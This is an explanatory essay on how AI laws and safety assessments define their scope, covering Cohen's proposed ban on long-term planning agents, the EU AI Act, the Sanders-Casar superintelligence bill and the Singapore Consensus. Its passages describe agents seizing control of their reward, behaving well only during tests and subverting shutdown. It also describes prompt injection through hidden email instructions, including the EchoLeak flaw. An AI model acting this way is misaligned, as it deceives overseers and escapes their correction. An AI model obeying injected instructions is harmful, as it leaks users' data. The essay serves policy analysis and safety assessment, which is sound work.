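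## How do laws and safety assessments draw the boundary?

A law applies whether or not anyone has reported an accident, so lawmakers must decide in advance which systems it covers. The formal tests of agency don't help much, because the results depend on which outcome the tester looks for and whether the scaffold counts as part of the system. Most existing laws and bills rely on properties that are easier to check, such as what a system is for, how much computation went into training it and what it can do.

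### A ban on long-term planners

The best-known proposal for a rule that covers only agents is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024 by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and three co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It addresses "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. The proposal would ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and have governments strictly control the resources for building them.

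Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent to maximise a reward that staff can withhold if they dislike what it does. A far-sighted agent would gain by taking control of the reward from the staff. Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing would reveal this. A capable agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and a test realistic enough to deceive the agent might give it a real opportunity to do harm. They therefore want regulators to act before such a system exists.

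The rule's main attraction is that it would exempt translation programs and face recognisers. But a regulator would have to decide how long "long-term" is. In reinforcement learning, developers usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor, γ, so a reward t steps away has a weight of γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still matter in training. With γ at 0.99 the figure is 100 steps, and with γ at 0.999 it is 1,000. A thousand steps is almost three years if each step is a day, but about 17 minutes if each step is a second.

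The word "designed" is a bigger problem, because a rule about what developers design would miss behaviour and agency that arise without being designed. Krueger's experiments produced far-sighted behaviour from a reward that covered only the current turn, and Bengio has since traced misalignment to agency that designers never specified.

Neither the EU's main AI law nor the recent American bills described below have adopted the category of long-term planning agents. The closest American text is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), a 2025 Senate bill. According to CongressDocket, its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a third element, the potential to modify itself to evade human control. The bill would require an evaluation programme for such systems, and it defines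 "advanced" AI as AI trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Senate has not debated it on the floor. Bengio has since worked on a predictor called Scientist AI, which developers could build instead of long-term planning agents.

### Europe's broad definition

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers much more than goal-directed agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It may adapt after release, but it doesn't have to.

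The Act's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. The steel-forecasting tool meets this low standard, and the Act covers it, even though a human buyer places every order. The recitals also exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so the product that reorders paper whenever stock falls below a hundred boxes probably isn't an AI system in this sense, even though it acts unsupervised for years.

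The definition also mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", but it still covers more than goal-directed agents, since even a face recogniser has an objective in the sense of a task it performs. However, the recitals add that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, which could include some cases of misalignment.

Because the definition is so broad, most of the Act's duties depend on how a system is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets demanding requirements for uses it lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. A program that ranks job applicants can therefore face stricter rules than an agent that spends a company's money, because ordinary purchasing isn't on the list.

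The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever product the model ends up in. The developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

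A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and one with 120 billion weights would take 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over it. Adding a scaffold changes neither figure. However, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, among other criteria. Agency can therefore affect a developer's duties under the Act, but only as one of several considerations.

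### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as any system that either outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would also have to stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.

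Another provision covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes the bill's definition of a "precursor" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six precursors and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers.

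Both of these traits describe capability. A system that could automate AI research would be illegal even if it stopped whenever its operator told it to. Other parts of the proposal come closer to agency. The second definition of superintelligence requires an ability to plan and act, and the bill's official summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's outline from early September, also lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous capabilities to be removed at the department's direction. But a system can be able to subvert a shutdown without being inclined to. The bill is best described as a capability rule that includes some abilities typical of agents, and a system could fall under the ban without having any goal of its own.

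Reason's main objection is that this covers AI already in use. The sponsors' press release says that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the traits they want to ban. The criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer facing prison needs to know where the boundary is, and "could lead to" gives little guidance, even if supporters could reply that the bill is meant to pause current development. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, also thinks the proposal overreaches. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

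The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. *Reason* points out that the existing bill uses this term once and never defines it.

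### One model, two products

Suppose a company's buyers use a language model in a chat window to ask about contract terms. A month later, an engineer adds fifty lines of code that let the same model read the company's email, place orders and retry orders that fail. The chatbot is now a deployed AI agent, though its weights haven't changed and the developer that trained it may not know about the new code.

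| Rule | What brings a system into scope | Would the new scaffold matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's proposal | Long-term planning by design, plus high capability | Perhaps, if the model and scaffold count as one algorithm |
| EU AI Act, rules for products | Mainly what people use the system for | Only if it changes the use |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Generality, and training computation for the strictest duties | Very little |
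| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superhuman ability, or one precursor trait | Only if it adds a banned ability |

Sanders and Casar's outline tries to deal with this problem by covering systems that have superhuman abilities or "can easily be modified" to have them. Adding fifty lines of code is an easy modification, so a developer could not escape the ban by selling the model without its scaffold. But the developer would also be responsible for any scaffold that a customer could quickly write.

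Turning a chat model into an agent changes the dangers more than the legal position. Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to forward the company's contracts to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. If a buyer pastes the email into a chat window, the model may give a misleading summary, whereas an agent that reads the email may send the contracts.

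Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same contrast in their survey of agent safety, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, to argue that agency amplifies risks that chat systems also carry. In another of their examples, persuasion in a chat can go no further than the conversation, whereas a persuaded agent can act on the idea over many steps. They also note that one small early mistake can lead to a series of damaging actions. The argument is convincing, and it is supported by the finding that models often comply with more harmful requests when they run as agents, but examples alone can't show how much worse the risks become.

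It is also unclear how much of the amplification comes from agency. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant expose private data without the user clicking on anything. The attack depended on the assistant's access to the data and didn't require it to have a long-term plan or a goal of its own. A law that covered only autonomous agents might not cover this kind of assistant, but a rule about access to sensitive data and tools would.

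### Guidance written for agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds a companion report on managing the risks of agents to its main report on research priorities for AI safety in general. The companion report treats agents separately because they can act, with direct effects on their environment and the systems they connect to.

The companion report is organised around ten principles, several of which would make no sense for a face recogniser. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, so a purchasing agent that compares prices shouldn't have access to the payroll. "Traceable identity" lets an investigator find out which agent placed an order and on whose behalf. "Interruptibility" means that people can stop an agent partway through a task. The others are auditability, validated deployment, resilience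 to attacks, stability when many agents interact, safeguards during operation, legibility and human oversight.

Engineers can follow these practical instructions, for example by limiting an agent's permissions, without knowing whether a product is goal-directed in any deeper sense. But the contributors acknowledge that the evidence behind the principles varies in quality. Research is still at an early stage on multi-agent systems and on agentic supply chains, in which one company's agent relies on components from others. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face falls under multi-agent systems. The Consensus describes itself as a scientific document, not a policy one, so it doesn't give legislators a legal definition to copy.

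The main report covers much of what the ten principles leave out. Its priorities include keeping knowledge about weapons out of training data, removing the ability to make sexual images of real people, and preventing chatbots from reinforcing users' harmful beliefs. To prevent that reinforcement, it recommends testing for mental-health effects with a gradual release, as in clinical trials. A ministry that adopted only the companion report would have sensible rules for purchasing agents but hardly any for chatbots that reinforce delusions.

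Even guidance for agents has to define them, and a definition can exclude the wrong systems. Qi and colleagues define agentic AI as having persistent objectives and as planning, acting and adapting "under explicit human oversight", security policies and other constraints. This is a reasonable description of how a good agent should work, but it would be a very bad legal definition, because a company could take its agent outside the law by removing the oversight.

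### Model, system or operation

Assessors have to decide what to assess as well as which products need assessment. The narrowest choice is the model. They can measure its knowledge of how to make weapons, its skill at writing software for breaking into computers, and how often it deceives people in simulations. Every company that builds on the model can use the results, so one thorough assessment can serve thousands of products. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this may also be the last chance to intervene, because anyone who downloads the model can alter it and put it in any scaffold. The Singapore Consensus estimates that such open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

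But whether a model's output is safe depends partly on things outside the model. A payroll office or a thief might request a polite email asking staff to confirm their bank details. The text could be identical, so whether it is harmful depends on who sends it and to whom. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, reports growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model, though it still describes the safety of the underlying model as crucial. It also notes that companies using closed models usually get some safeguards from the supplier, such as filters on inputs and outputs, whereas those using open models have to add their own.

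An assessor of the assembled system would therefore examine the purchasing agent with its actual prompt, tools, memory and permissions. The assessor could plant an email with hidden instructions and see whether the agent obeys them. Qi and colleagues recommend looking at the steps as well as the result, for example by counting how often an agent breaks a constraint. An agent might cut costs by exactly 15 per cent but read the payroll files along the way. But these results soon go out of date, because the company may change the prompt every week and add a tool every month.

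The widest boundary takes in the whole operation, including the people who use the system and what happens to its output. François and colleagues give an example from medicine that involves no agent. Hospitals have increasingly used speech-to-text tools to write up consultations, and researchers found that such tools had put invented material into patients' records, including racial comments and treatments that never took place. A test of the model could measure how often it invents a sentence, but assessing whether a patient would be harmed requires knowing whether doctors check the transcript, whether the hospital keeps the recording and who else relies on the record.

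Suppose 1 per cent of the tool's transcripts contain invented material and a hospital produces 2,000 transcripts a week, 20 of them false. If doctors read each transcript and catch 90 per cent of the false ones, two remain. If the hospital then uses the time saved to book more patients, and busier doctors catch only half, ten remain. The model and the assembled product are as accurate as before, so only an assessment of the tool in operation would reveal the fivefold increase. Every hospital would need its own assessment, and many have nobody qualified to do it.

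The three kinds of assessment also place responsibility on different parties. The developer can answer for the model, the company that builds the product can answer for the assembled system, and the hospital can answer for how its doctors work. The Singapore contributors conclude that no single party can guarantee the safety of an agent. They are right, but this gives each party a reason to assume that another has done the checking.

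### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

A company can escape a narrow rule by changing a label or splitting a system in two. If a law covers AI that both plans and acts, the company can sell a planner that only writes recommendations and an ordinary script that carries them all out. Computation thresholds have a similar weakness. Four specialised models trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations each would all fall below the European threshold, although together they used 1.6 × 10²⁵.

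Direct evidence about agents is scarce because few laws single them out, but a New York City law on hiring software is a useful comparison. It requires employers to publish a bias audit of any automated tool used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fit that description. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without an audit might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that its managers still made the decisions. An agent law with an exemption for human approval could have the same problem, since a company might claim the exemption by having an employee approve hundreds of actions a day with little review.

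A broad rule is harder to avoid but can leave inspectors too little time for each system. A regulator with 2,000 inspector-days a year could spend 20 days on each system if the law covered 100 agents. If it covered 20,000 AI systems, each would get a tenth of a day, less than an hour, which is not enough to plant a single misleading email and study the result. The regulator could instead spend ten minutes reviewing a form for each system, which would take a little over 400 days, and then spend about eight days on each of the 200 most worrying systems, provided it could identify them from the forms.

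The European approach of a broad definition with stricter duties for some uses resembles this second plan, and there is some evidence that the sorting is difficult. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems under a draft of the AI Act. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40 per cent. The final text differs from the draft, so the unclear share may have changed. But the result suggests that a regulator with a broad definition still has to draw a difficult boundary later, between the systems that deserve close attention and the rest.

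One of the two errors is easier to correct than the other. A regulator that has all 20,000 systems on a register can reassign inspectors when it learns that it chose badly, but a regulator whose law covers only agents may never hear about the planner and the script. The regulator could close that gap by holding whoever connects the components responsible for what they do together, whatever the company calls them. The company would then need an up-to-date list of its AI systems, which is hard to keep when any engineer can turn a chatbot into an agent in an afternoon.
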